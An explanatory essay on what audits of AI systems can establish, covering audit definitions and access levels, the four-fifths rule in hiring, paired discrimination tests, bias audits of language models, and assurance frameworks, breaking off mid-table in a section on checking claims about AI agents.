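# Auditing AI systems: what audits can and cannot establish about ethical acceptability

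## What an audit is and what it is asked to show

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated expectations. It is meant to let others hold the people responsible to account. Employers use AI systems to screen job applicants, courts use them to estimate who will reoffend, and online platforms use them to decide what each visitor sees. Regulators, consultancies, journalists, campaign groups and academics audit such systems. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, found 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 that met their criteria for an audit study.

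Those criteria are a good guide to what counts as an audit. The examiners must be separate from the team that built the system, though they may work for the same company. They must examine a specific, named thing, so a study of a toy model that the researchers trained themselves does not count. Somebody must be able to use the findings to reach a judgement with consequences. Because of this last criterion, Birhane and colleagues left out many papers that measured fairness or safety in the abstract.

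Papers of that kind report evaluations, which are measurements that carry no duty to account for the results. A company that scores its model on a set of medical questions has evaluated the model. The score becomes part of an audit once a separate team compares it with a stated requirement and reports the result to someone who can act on it. An impact assessment is a forecast of what a system is likely to do to people, and an organisation usually makes it before it starts using the system. Audits can also take place before launch, but they examine something that already exists.

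AI auditing draws on two older practices. Social scientists have long run field tests for discrimination, in which matched pairs of people, alike except in one trait such as race, apply for the same job or flat. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against set rules and give an opinion that investors rely on. Current definitions of an AI audit still lean towards one or the other. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing systems and defined an audit as an empirical study that investigates such a system for potentially problematic behaviour. As in a field test, the researcher looks for a suspected wrong. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) is closer to financial auditing, describing an audit as a systematic, evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards set beforehand.

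### Who audits, what they examine and what they can see

A developer can audit its own system, provided that the auditors are separate from the engineers. Internal auditors see a great deal, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders seldom regard their work as independent and seldom get to read the results. A company can also hire a firm, by choice or because a law requires an audit, and it then usually picks and pays its own examiner. Outsiders, often journalists or university researchers, can also audit a system uninvited. Nobody assigns them a target, so they can investigate the concerns of the public they work for. However, they struggle to get information, and a company that dislikes their findings may retaliate.

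Researchers differ on whether to call a hired audit firm internal or external. Birhane and colleagues call it internal because it has a contract with the company it examines, while Verma and colleagues count recognised audit firms as external. A third-party audit is one done by people who neither built the system nor use it, so the term covers both hired firms and uninvited outsiders.

Audits differ in what they examine as much as in who conducts them. For a tool that reads job applications and decides who gets an interview, an auditor could examine the model, the trained program that scores each application. The auditor could also examine the product in use, which includes the model, the pass mark that one employer chose, the people who apply there, and the recruiter who can overrule a score. Or the auditor could instead examine the organisation's procedures, such as who approved the tool,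 what testing the vendor documented and who deals with complaints. Under the EU's AI Act, outside bodies that member states appoint do this last kind of work for certain high-risk systems, checking technical documentation and how the developer manages risk. A good result for one of the three does not guarantee a good result for the others. For example, the model may score everyone sensibly while the employer sets a pass mark that excludes people who could do the job.

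Auditors also differ in how much access they have to a system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define the usual terms. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the activations (the values it computes while handling a particular input) and the gradients (how far the output would shift if one of those numbers changed). The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further) to look for abilities it does not normally show. Grey-box access covers everything in between. In one version, the auditor can run any test on the model but cannot copy it.

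Casper and colleagues add a separate category, outside-the-box access, for information about how a developer built and deployed the system: training data, source code, documentation, and the results of internal tests. They argue that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditors had. At the start of 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied mainly on black-box access. Some hiring audits need even less access, because the auditor may work from an employer's records of who applied and who got through, without ever sending the tool an application.

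### From a measurement to a judgement

Suppose an auditor does that with the interview tool. In one group, 200 people applied and the tool passed 60. In another, 100 applied and it passed 21. The auditor could make three kinds of claim in the report. The first is a measured fact, that the tool passed 30% of one group and 21% of the other. The second is that this gap is too large under some rule. This is a claim about conformity to a criterion, which is the standard the auditor compares the facts with. The third is that the employer ought not to use the tool. This is a claim about ethical acceptability, which is whether the use is justified, all things considered, to the people it affects. The second and third claims each require a premise that the previous claim does not contain.

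The usual criterion in US employment law is the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted with other agencies in 1978. The rule works on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

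impact ratio = (21 ÷ 100) ÷ (60 ÷ 200) = 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70

Under the guidelines that the EEOC (2024) shares with those other agencies, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different rate of selection that puts a group at a disadvantage. The tool's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold. The rule predates AI hiring tools by decades, but the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) addressed how the existing requirements may apply to them.

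Even the measured ratio depends on choices about who counts as an applicant. Under the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a companion to the guidelines, a person who voluntarily withdraws is no longer an applicant. If 15 of the 100 people in the second group had dropped out before the tool read their applications, and nobody in the first group had, the second group's rate would be 21 out of 85, or 24.7%. The ratio would then be 0.82, above the line, even though the same people would get interviews.

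If both groups really had the same prospects with this tool, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this wide, in one direction or the other, in about one sample in ten. The usual convention for statistical significance requires less than one in twenty, so the difference is not significant. With ten times as many applicants and the same percentages, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance would produce such a gap less than once in a million samples. The ratio therefore measures the size of a gap but not how firmly the data establish it. The agencies knew this when they chose the ratio. They decided against relying mainly on significance tests because, in small samples, such tests often fail to confirm even a large real difference.

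The agencies make an exception for very small numbers. In one of their examples, an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, but the agencies would not find adverse impact on four hires alone. They also consider it generally wrong to act where one different choice would reverse which group comes out ahead. For the interview tool, seven places would have to move from the first group to the second before the order reversed. The tool fails the rule of thumb, but a statistician would call the evidence only suggestive. The sensible next step is to collect more data, which the guidelines allow. Where numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at the same procedure in use elsewhere.

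A ratio above 0.80 does not clear a tool either. The agencies give the example of an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record, which would disqualify 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white ones. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and because national figures support the comparison, the agencies would still find adverse impact. The ratio can also miss disparities between groups defined by more than one trait, because the guidelines involve comparing men with women and one race with another but don't require comparing, say, black women with black men. If a tool receives 100 applications from each of four groups and passes 20 white men, 40 white women, 40 black men and 20 black women, its ratio is 1.00 by both sex and race, even though black women pass half as often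 as black men.

Adverse impact also does not amount to unlawful discrimination. The agencies describe the four-fifths rule as a basis for a first inference and for requiring more information. They look first at the whole selection process for a job, and the interview tool is only one stage of it, so a ratio of 0.70 at that stage may not be the figure that matters to them. If a case under Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination, goes to trial, the complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The auditor's table of selection rates contains almost none of this evidence, so somebody still has to find out whether high scorers do better work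 and whether another tool would have served.

Criteria also change and are disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the US Justice Department's legal advisers, declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. It argues that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of intent, and so push them to choose by race to avoid lawsuits. On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The EEOC nonetheless plans to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency aims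 to issue the final rule in November 2026 and have it take effect in January 2027. A tool with a ratio of 0.70 could thus be in serious legal difficulty under one reading of the statute and in almost none under another, even with the same applicant data.

An audit can satisfy the text of a standard without achieving what the standard's developers intended. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied a US standard for auditing the software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. They examined five published audit reports and judged that all of them could count as compliant. The standard's developers had wanted laboratories to restrict the use of the software wherever testing showed that it failed, but the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. Loose wording made this possible, because a requirement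 to "consider" or "address" a factor can be met with little or no testing. Five reports are a small sample, but they are enough to show that the problem can occur. It matters because courts weigh compliance with such standards when they decide whether a jury may see the evidence.

Ethical acceptability is even harder to establish from an impact ratio. Suppose the interview tool ignored the applications and drew lots. Its impact ratio would be close to 1.00 in any large pool, but a well-qualified applicant it rejected would have good reason to object. Now suppose the 0.70 arose because the employer had advertised widely in the second group and attracted many people without a licence that the job requires. Under the guidelines, special recruiting can make a pool atypical, and plenty of people would find that tool acceptable. Judging either case requires deciding what employers owe applicants,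 which might include relevant grounds for a decision, an explanation or a chance to have a human look again. Selection rates can't settle that question. Verma and colleagues list ethical standards alongside legal and technical ones as things an auditor can check for compliance. An auditor can do this where somebody has written the ethical standard down, but people can still dispute whether the standard is right.

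People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about what audits are worth. Some value them because they expose wrongs that companies would not have disclosed. Others believe audits can provide assurance, meaning a reasoned statement, with a stated degree of confidence, that a claim about a system or organisation is true. Others object that examining one system at a time misses collective effects, which arise only from many systems or many users together. The harshest critics think audits mainly protect the organisations they examine. These groups disagree on five questions: whether a measured result can settle whether a system is acceptable, how much finding no problems shows, whether audits change what organisations do (New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools are a test case), whether experiments on users can reveal effects on a whole society, and whether shared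 algorithms cause harm that no single audit would find.

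## The case for audits as a way of exposing wrongs

People who test systems from outside argue that an audit can prove a harm exists, and that they need nobody's permission to run one. An early case involved SABRE, the computer system that travel agents across the United States used to search for flights. American Airlines owned SABRE, and its staff had learned that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen. Agents and rival airlines noticed, from search results alone, that the first result was often an American flight that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that federal investigations followed, and that the airline's president told Congress it had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to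 anyone who asked.

Researchers have since made this kind of detection systematic. The audits Bandy reviewed exposed search engines that distorted what people saw and advertising systems that discriminated. Social scientists widely regard a method older than any of these systems as the gold standard for proving discrimination, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025). Many later audits of algorithms borrow that method's logic.

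### How a paired test works

A rejected applicant can rarely prove discrimination, because the employer may have had a reason that the applicant cannot see. Hiring statistics have a similar weakness, because a gap between groups might reflect something in the applications that researchers never saw. In a paired test, researchers avoid this problem by writing both applications themselves and varying only one trait, such as race, which they signal through the name.

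US government economists developed the approach in the 1970s to study housing. Some studies send actors in person, but two actors always differ in more than race, and actors who know the purpose of a study may behave in ways that produce the expected result. Written applications largely avoid both problems. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, ran the best-known test of this sort in Boston and Chicago:

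1. They took real résumés from two job websites, removed the names, and changed schools and employers so that a Boston résumé could pass as a Chicago one and the reverse. They sorted the results into stronger and weaker résumés.
2. They picked first names that were distinctively white or black in Massachusetts birth records. They then asked 30 people about each name and dropped those that people did not readily connect with the expected race.
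3. For most job advertisements they chose two stronger and two weaker résumés, and drew at random which one of each two would carry a black-sounding name.
4. They recorded which applicants the employer phoned or emailed about an interview.

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in 2001 and 2002. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names. An applicant with a black-sounding name would have needed roughly eight more years of experience to make up the difference. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate for white-sounding names from 8.5% to 10.8%. For black-sounding names the rate rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

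The impact ratio here is 0.67, slightly worse than the 0.70 of the interview tool discussed earlier, but it is much stronger evidence because each résumé was equally likely to be sent under Emily's name or Lakisha's. One group could therefore have better qualifications only by chance, and chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in ten thousand such experiments. So the employers as a group could not explain the gap by saying that the black applicants were less qualified.

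Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that a callback is not a job offer, that many black applicants do not have distinctively black names, and that newspaper advertisements are only one way to find work. The study also could not show that any particular employer had discriminated. Nobody got a callback for 83% of the advertisements, and the four résumés sent to each employer differed in content, so any single choice might have had an innocent explanation. The evidence of discrimination is the overall imbalance, with employers favouring the white-sounding applicants in 111 cases and the black-sounding ones in 46.

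In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) tested 108 large companies to learn which ones discriminated. They mostly used software to fill in online application forms. At each company they aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies, each in a different county, and sent each vacancy four pairs of applications over several days. Each pair had one distinctively white name and one distinctively black name. A company could receive up to 1,000 applications, and the total was 83,643.

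Employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants within 30 days and 23.0% of the black-named ones. The gap was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.2 in the earlier study. As a proportion of the black contact rate, it was about 9%, compared with 50%. This larger proportional drop does not show that discrimination nearly vanished between the studies. Employers in the newer study contacted applicants nearly three times as often overall, so the same gap in points would be a smaller proportion of the contact rate. The newer study also covered only very large companies, which may discriminate less than others.

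The average is also a poor guide to how a typical company behaves, because the gap varied so much between companies. Kline and colleagues estimated that the worst fifth of companies caused nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost. They flagged 23 companies as discriminating, and expected at most about one of the 23 to be a mistake. Companies differed even more in how they treated men and women than in how they treated applicants of different races. Some favoured men and others favoured women, so contact rates were almost equal overall, and a study that measured only the market as a whole would have found no discrimination by sex.

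*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) named the companies, which were still anonymous in 2022, and graded 97 of them. Companies with the worst grade favoured white applicants by 24% on average, and those with the best by 3%. Only two companies received the worst grade at first, but the number rose to nine when the researchers also used each company's industry as evidence. A summary of the same title from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute (BFI, 2024) reports the largest racial gaps among car dealers and car-parts shops, and lists AutoNation as an example. The researchers warn that the grades are not findings that anyone broke the law. They hope customers, employees and executives will respond to the publicity sooner than regulators could act.

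The gaps in the experiment varied little between the outside vendors whose systems ran the companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why some employers had larger gaps than others. Companies that made their callbacks from a few central phone numbers had much smaller gaps, which suggests that how a company organises its recruiting matters more.

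### From a whole market to one product

Early housing audits sampled many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was. Bertrand and Mullainathan likewise sampled a whole market. Sandvig and colleagues point out that an audit of an online platform usually has one target. A study of "all search engines" would make little sense in countries where Google handled up to 98% of searches. An algorithm audit is therefore closer to investigative journalism or a prosecution than to a survey, and the company has strong reason to resist it. Sandvig and colleagues describe five ways to conduct one.

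In a code audit, the researcher reads the program's code. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it can help spammers. A researcher who has access may still not find the harm, because code seldom contains an explicit instruction to discriminate, and harmful behaviour may appear only when the program runs on particular data. After Reddit had published most of its ranking code, expert programmers still disagreed in public about what part of it did. Despite these limits, Bandy listed code audits in 2021 among the methods that deserved more attention.

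Researchers can survey a platform's users without its cooperation, asking them what they saw or to share their searches and results. But people misremember, and are reluctant to discuss their health or finances. If poorer users report worse results, researchers also can't tell from the survey whether the platform treated them differently or they searched for different things.

In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform many queries and records the results. Journalists at *The Atlantic* used this method to find 76,897 film categories on Netflix. Scraping suits public information, but because nobody assigns users to groups at random, it has the same difficulty showing what causes a result as a survey does. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, offers regulators a similar list of methods. It counts audits through a platform's API, the interface the platform provides for other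 programs, as a sixth method.

Sock-puppet audits come closest to the paired test. Researchers run automated accounts that pose as users, give them different traits, and record what the system shows each one. They can study sensitive traits such as HIV status without asking any real person to reveal them. However, they deceive the platform and feed it false data, which probably violates its terms of service.

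The last design replaces the automated accounts with recruited people, paid or volunteer, who carry out set tasks. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising of the five designs. They read US law in 2014 as allowing researchers to hire people for these tasks but forbidding the use of a program that acts like a user, a distinction they admitted seems absurd.

Auditing a system without permission can be legally risky. A lawyer told one of the researchers who proposed the five audit designs that scraping almost certainly violated the US statute on computer crime. Consumer Reports (2022) later found that fear of lawsuits still discouraged outside auditors, and asked lawmakers to change the rules. Testing people without their consent also needs a moral defence, because it wastes the time of people who have done nothing wrong as well as those who have. Researchers generally accept such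 testing when the evidence is important enough. They were less forgiving in 2001, when a Columbia business professor sent New York restaurants false complaints of food poisoning to study customer service. His dean called it an egregious error of judgement, and about two dozen restaurant owners sued.

Sometimes a tester only has to use a product that is already for sale. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that labelled photographs of faces as male or female. *Gender Shades* found that two of the standard collections of photographs for testing face analysis consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%). A high error rate for a small group barely changes the overall rate. If darker-skinned women made up 5% of a test set and a system mislabelled 35% of them, those errors would add less than two percentage points to its overall error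 rate. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new collection balanced by sex and skin type. The systems mislabelled up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women in it, but no more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

*Gender Shades* used photographs of different people and counted errors by checking each system's output against a label for the photograph, so it did not need a paired test. An audit of job application scoring does need one, because nobody knows the correct score for an application and the researcher has to hold everything but the name constant. The *Gender Shades* figures describe products from 2018 and should not be taken as a guide to current ones, but they showed that a system could have a high average score and still not work for everyone.

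### Testing language models

Paired tests are much easier to run on language models than on employers. An employer might notice eight nearly identical applications, but a researcher can submit each one to a model in a separate conversation, so that none affects its response to the others. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, did this with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. They asked models to rate each applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

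The audit began with impact ratios for one model, GPT-3.5, and the results were confusing. If only a rating of 5 counted as a pass, women did better than men, and black and Hispanic applicants did better than white ones. If a 4 was enough, white applicants did better. If a 3 was enough, the groups were almost equal. The estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones would not have shown whether the gaps came from bias in the model or differences in the applicants' quality.

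The researchers then changed names, pronouns and similar details to make eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, ratings were moderately higher for women than men, and generally higher for Asian, black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. Since the versions of each application were otherwise identical, the differences in ratings must have come from how the models responded to the changed details.

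The experiment established that these models, given these applications, did not ignore race and sex. An employer who had claimed that they did would have been wrong. The experiment does not establish that language models in general favour women or minorities, because the models tested are several generations old and other studies that Gaebler and colleagues cite found disparities in the opposite direction on different tasks.

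In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in AI agents, which are language models that make decisions and act on someone's behalf. They searched everyday life rather than hiring, an obvious place to look for bias and one that regulators already examine. They took activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 turn them into small decisions, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The model then played 20 invented people from each of several groups, which differed by race, gender identity or political ideology, and chose for each person. A scenario went into the collection if the groups' choices differed by more than chance would readily explain and it passed a screening by two researchers.

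The search covered 804 pairs of an activity and a trait, and found 506 cases across all 17 areas of life in the survey. In one, only a quarter of the "very conservative" characters filled in the census online, while everyone in the other ideological groups did. In another, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. When the researchers ran 306 of the cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups ranked in the same order more than 92% of the time on both models.

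The 63% rate (506 of 804 combinations) does not measure how common bias is in everyday decisions, because the researchers were looking for disparities. When a scenario showed none, they let the model write another, up to three more times. With four attempts and a one-in-twenty threshold, chance alone could produce about 150 cases. That is far fewer than 506, so most of the cases are probably real. The design is also looser than a strict paired test. The model wrote separate names, backgrounds and personalities for each group, so a gap may have arisen when it wrote those descriptions or when it chose for the people described.

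Alexander and colleagues then asked 500 people to compare the cases in pairs and choose which more urgently deserved a review for bias, collecting 8,010 choices. Individuals agreed with one another on repeated pairs only 52.9% of the time, barely above chance, though their combined choices did show some cases to be more serious than others. They also disagreed about whether particular cases were wrong at all. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this portrayed women as fearful, while another thought it realistic. Most people agree that an employer should not prefer Emily to Lakisha because of her name, so little further argument is needed to conclude that a measured gap in hiring is wrong. Much more is needed for a siren or a name tag, even if the gap is measured just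 as soundly.

### Why a failed test proves more than a passed one

A company that says its hiring tool treats men and women alike makes a claim about every application the tool might receive. An audit can refute that claim with one well-established counterexample, but cannot confirm it, however many paired applications from men and women get the same result. Many outside auditors accept this limit. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit's humble goal as "to expose blind spots rather than validate performance". Some US lawmakers had proposed using audits such as *Gender Shades* as a condition for approving facial recognition. Raji and colleagues objected that a bad result can be grounds for delaying or stopping a system's use, but a good one cannot justify using it.

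Their own tests illustrate the danger. In October 2019 they ran photographs of 80 celebrities through face-analysis products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. When the products labelled people as male or female, the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. Earlier public audits had tested both companies on this task, and both had since released new versions. Clarifai, which had not faced such an audit, had a gap of 19.10 points. In estimating age, however, Microsoft had a gap of 29.47 points and Amazon 29.10, with darker-skinned women worst off in both. The male-or-female results alone would have made the Microsoft and Amazon products look nearly free of disparity.

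Raji and colleagues also doubted that the task itself was acceptable. A product that sorts everyone into male and female excludes people who are neither, and it can harm transgender people even if its error rates are the same for every skin type.

A hiring tool that deletes names and pronouns before scoring an application will pass a name-swapping test, because changing the name cannot change the score. Gaebler and colleagues point out that this result would be correct but offer only limited assurance. When they removed these details from the Texas applications, the differences in pass rates between groups changed little, and race and sex were still predictable from what remained. Past jobs and ways of speaking can reveal a person's race or sex, so a model could penalise a group even without access to names.

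Kline and colleagues make a similar point about employers. A company could cite equal treatment in a paired test to defend itself, but it would probably need more evidence, because bias might arise later in hiring or affect applicants with other qualifications.

### Does changing a name isolate race?

In discrimination cases, US courts often ask a question much like the one a paired test answers. One ruling, which Phenomenal World (2019) quotes, said the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Critics reply that everything else could not have been the same, because race affects where people grow up, which schools they attend and how others treat them.

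Kohler-Hausmann (2019) takes the objection further in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, arguing that discrimination is a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. On this account, finding that race caused a decision is not enough to detect discrimination. One also needs an account of the social meanings and practices that make up racial categories, and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories.

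Researchers who run paired tests can answer that they claim to change only the employer's perception of an applicant's race, not the race itself. Bertrand and Mullainathan say that, strictly speaking, their results concern how names sound. Kline and colleagues argue that an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race has treated people unequally in the sense the Civil Rights Act forbids, whether the employer acts out of dislike or because of a belief about who works harder.

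That reply depends on the names signalling race rather than something else, such as social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by comparing the callback rate for each first name with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues compared names within each combination of race and sex. They found no clear sign, for example, that employers preferred some black women's names to others, as one might expect if employers were mainly reacting to class. These checks make class an unlikely explanation for the whole gap, though they can't separate race from everything an employer associates with it.

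Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether the effect of perceived race is the same as discrimination. The answer matters, they note, because studies of this kind can support or discredit accusations in court. In the Texas experiment, for example, the models rated black applicants above otherwise identical white ones. Some people would call that discrimination, and others would call it a fair correction for disadvantages that a résumé doesn't record.

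The objection matters less for a finding like Bertrand and Mullainathan's. Employers passed over applicants because of their names, even though the résumés were as good as those of applicants they called. That is wrong under almost any theory of what employers owe applicants, however one defines race. The objection is more serious when a paired test finds nothing. The employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record will treat Emily and Lakisha identically if neither application mentions an arrest, so the test will miss the rule's unequal effect.

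## The case for audits as assurance

An employer choosing a hiring tool or a hospital buying diagnostic software has to decide whether to rely on it. A list of faults that outsiders happened to find is only limited help, because nobody may have examined a tool with no known faults. Supporters of assurance think audits can give these buyers a positive reason for confidence.

Audits can provide assurance without proving that a tool will treat every future applicant fairly, which no set of passed tests could do. Financial auditors check a sample of payments, compare the books with bank records, and look at who can approve spending. They then give an opinion on whether the accounts contain a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to change a reader's decision. Lenders rely on that opinion, although it doesn't prove the accounts are free of errors and is sometimes wrong. It covers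 one company's accounts for one year, judged by accounting rules the auditors did not write. Applying this approach to AI would mean making narrower claims about systems, giving auditors more access, and examining how an organisation works as well as what its system produces.

### Holding an organisation to its own principles

Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) noted in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that more than 75 organisations had published ethical guidelines for AI. The guidelines mostly agreed on five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, acting justly and being able to explain decisions. Such general principles commit organisations to little, and an organisation can pick whichever ones justify what it already does.

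Ethics-based auditing is meant to close the gap between such principles and practice. An auditor assesses whether the past or present behaviour of a person, a department or a system is consistent with stated principles. Suppose the employer with the interview tool has promised that any rejected applicant can ask for a human review. Because testing the tool's scores can't show whether the employer keeps this promise, the auditor would find out whether rejection letters mention it, how many people asked for a review, who reviewed their applications, and how often the reviewer changed the result.

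Mökander and colleagues point out that most serious errors in automated decisions come from flawed requirements rather than mistakes in the code, so a tool can do harm even when it does exactly what its designers specified. They therefore recommend combining audits of the reasoning behind decisions, the source code, and the effects on people. They also want auditing to continue through design, launch and use, because a system that learns from new data can drift from the behaviour an auditor approved.

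Mökander and colleagues concede that their proposal has limits. It takes the principles as given, so an organisation may adopt a published set or write its own, provided the principles are coherent and justifiable. They do not try to settle disputes in moral philosophy or choose between definitions of fairness that no system can satisfy at the same time. They say that such an audit cannot guarantee good outcomes and does not determine how managers should act on the findings. They also warn that organisations may game the process and that nobody has settled who should audit whom.

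An ethics-based audit gives assurance that an organisation keeps its commitments. This is valuable because applicants who were promised a human review have a legitimate complaint if nobody carries it out. But an employer whose only declared principle was to fill vacancies quickly could also pass. Despite its name, the audit establishes only conformity to a criterion, which the audited organisation may have written itself.

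### Auditing a system before its launch

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) worked out what such an audit would involve inside a company, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google. Deborah Raji also led the tests of face-analysis products in *Saving Face*, which could only begin once those products were on sale. An internal audit can stop a product before it reaches anyone. It has five stages, shown here as they might apply to the interview tool:

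1. **Scoping.** The auditors study the product's purpose and the company's principles, and ask whom the product could harm. They might question whether any applicant should be rejected before a person has read the application.
2. **Mapping.** They work out who is building the tool and who will be affected by it, and interview the engineers and managers about how they made their decisions.
3. **Collecting documents.** They gather the records that the developers should have kept, including a description of where the training data came from and a "model card", a short statement of what the model is for and how well it performs for different groups. If a record does not exist, the auditors report that too.
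4. **Testing.** They run the tool, deliberately try to make it fail, and rank the risks by how likely and how serious they are.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage, agree with the developers on what to fix, and write a report. They can recommend that the company abandon the product.

Raji and her co-authors borrowed much of this from industries where failures kill people. Aerospace engineers, for example, list every way a part could fail, with likely causes and consequences, before the aircraft flies. An aircraft maker with good test results but no such list would struggle to persuade a regulator that it had tested for the right failures. Similarly, if the interview tool passes a name-swapping test, the result is more reassuring when the auditors also know that the developers considered proxies for race, such as a postcode, and checked for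 them.

Internal auditors may share their employer's interests, which is the usual weakness of internal audits. Raji and her co-authors acknowledge this and present internal audits as a complement to external ones. Any confidence the five stages produce is mainly among the company's managers.

### Criteria, evidence and an opinion

Outsiders need an independent opinion, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit" to provide one, modeled on financial auditing. The auditor starts from written criteria, which may come from a law, and the company supplies evidence that it meets each one. The auditor then checks the evidence, decides whether each criterion is met, and gives an overall opinion.

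For the interview tool, one criterion might be that the employer calculated impact ratios for all of last year's applicants. The auditor would ask for the raw records and repeat the calculation. A second criterion might be that a named manager reviews those ratios and has the authority to suspend the tool. The auditor would check this by reading the minutes of meetings and interviewing the manager. If the minutes showed that nobody had discussed the ratios since the spring, the employer would fail the second criterion even if every ratio was above 0.80.

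Splitting the work up like this lets a reader see which requirement the employer failed, and a second auditor with the same records should reach the same result. Financial auditors also have established ways of expressing doubt. Besides a clean opinion, they can give an adverse one or a qualified one that makes an exception for a particular problem, and they can decline to give an opinion if they could not get enough evidence. A public report on an AI system that ended with "we could not obtain enough evidence" would be more useful than a confident summary of whatever tests the auditor managed to run.

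However, the opinion can be no better than the criteria. The forensic laboratories described earlier met a standard that required them to "consider" certain factors, and their reports gave little assurance about the software. An auditor who works strictly from a list also has no duty to report a serious problem that isn't on it. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditing has long had quality safeguards, while those for AI audits are only beginning to appear.

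Some supporters of criterion audits also sell them. Several of the framework's authors worked for BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms for paying clients. Mökander and colleagues list others in the market in 2021, including the accounting firms PwC and Deloitte and the start-up ORCAA. Lam and colleagues draw on their experience with clients, which is useful for designing an audit procedure. But selling audits also gives these firms a financial interest in laws that require audits, and in criteria that clients can meet at a reasonable price.

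### What makes a claim checkable

Companies now make claims about AI agents, and many of these claims are too vague for any auditor to check. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, set out four things that somebody must specify before an audit begins:

- the policy the agent is supposed to follow, including which version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
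- the records that would settle it, who writes them, and whether an auditor can get them;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

ISAE 3000 is an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Before accepting a job under this standard, a practitioner asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. Zhao and colleagues adapted these conditions. The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet them, and this is clear without examining any logs.

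An invented example shows how the method works. A firm has an agent that summarises documents and emails them to people, and the firm says that a person approves every external email. Zhao and colleagues rewrite this as a claim about every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. A person must have approved each one beforehand, through a permission that names the recipient and identifies the exact file. Three separate systems keep the relevant records. The agent logs what it did, an authorisation server logs the permissions people gave, and the mail gateway logs what left the building. The auditor compares them:

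| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Finding |
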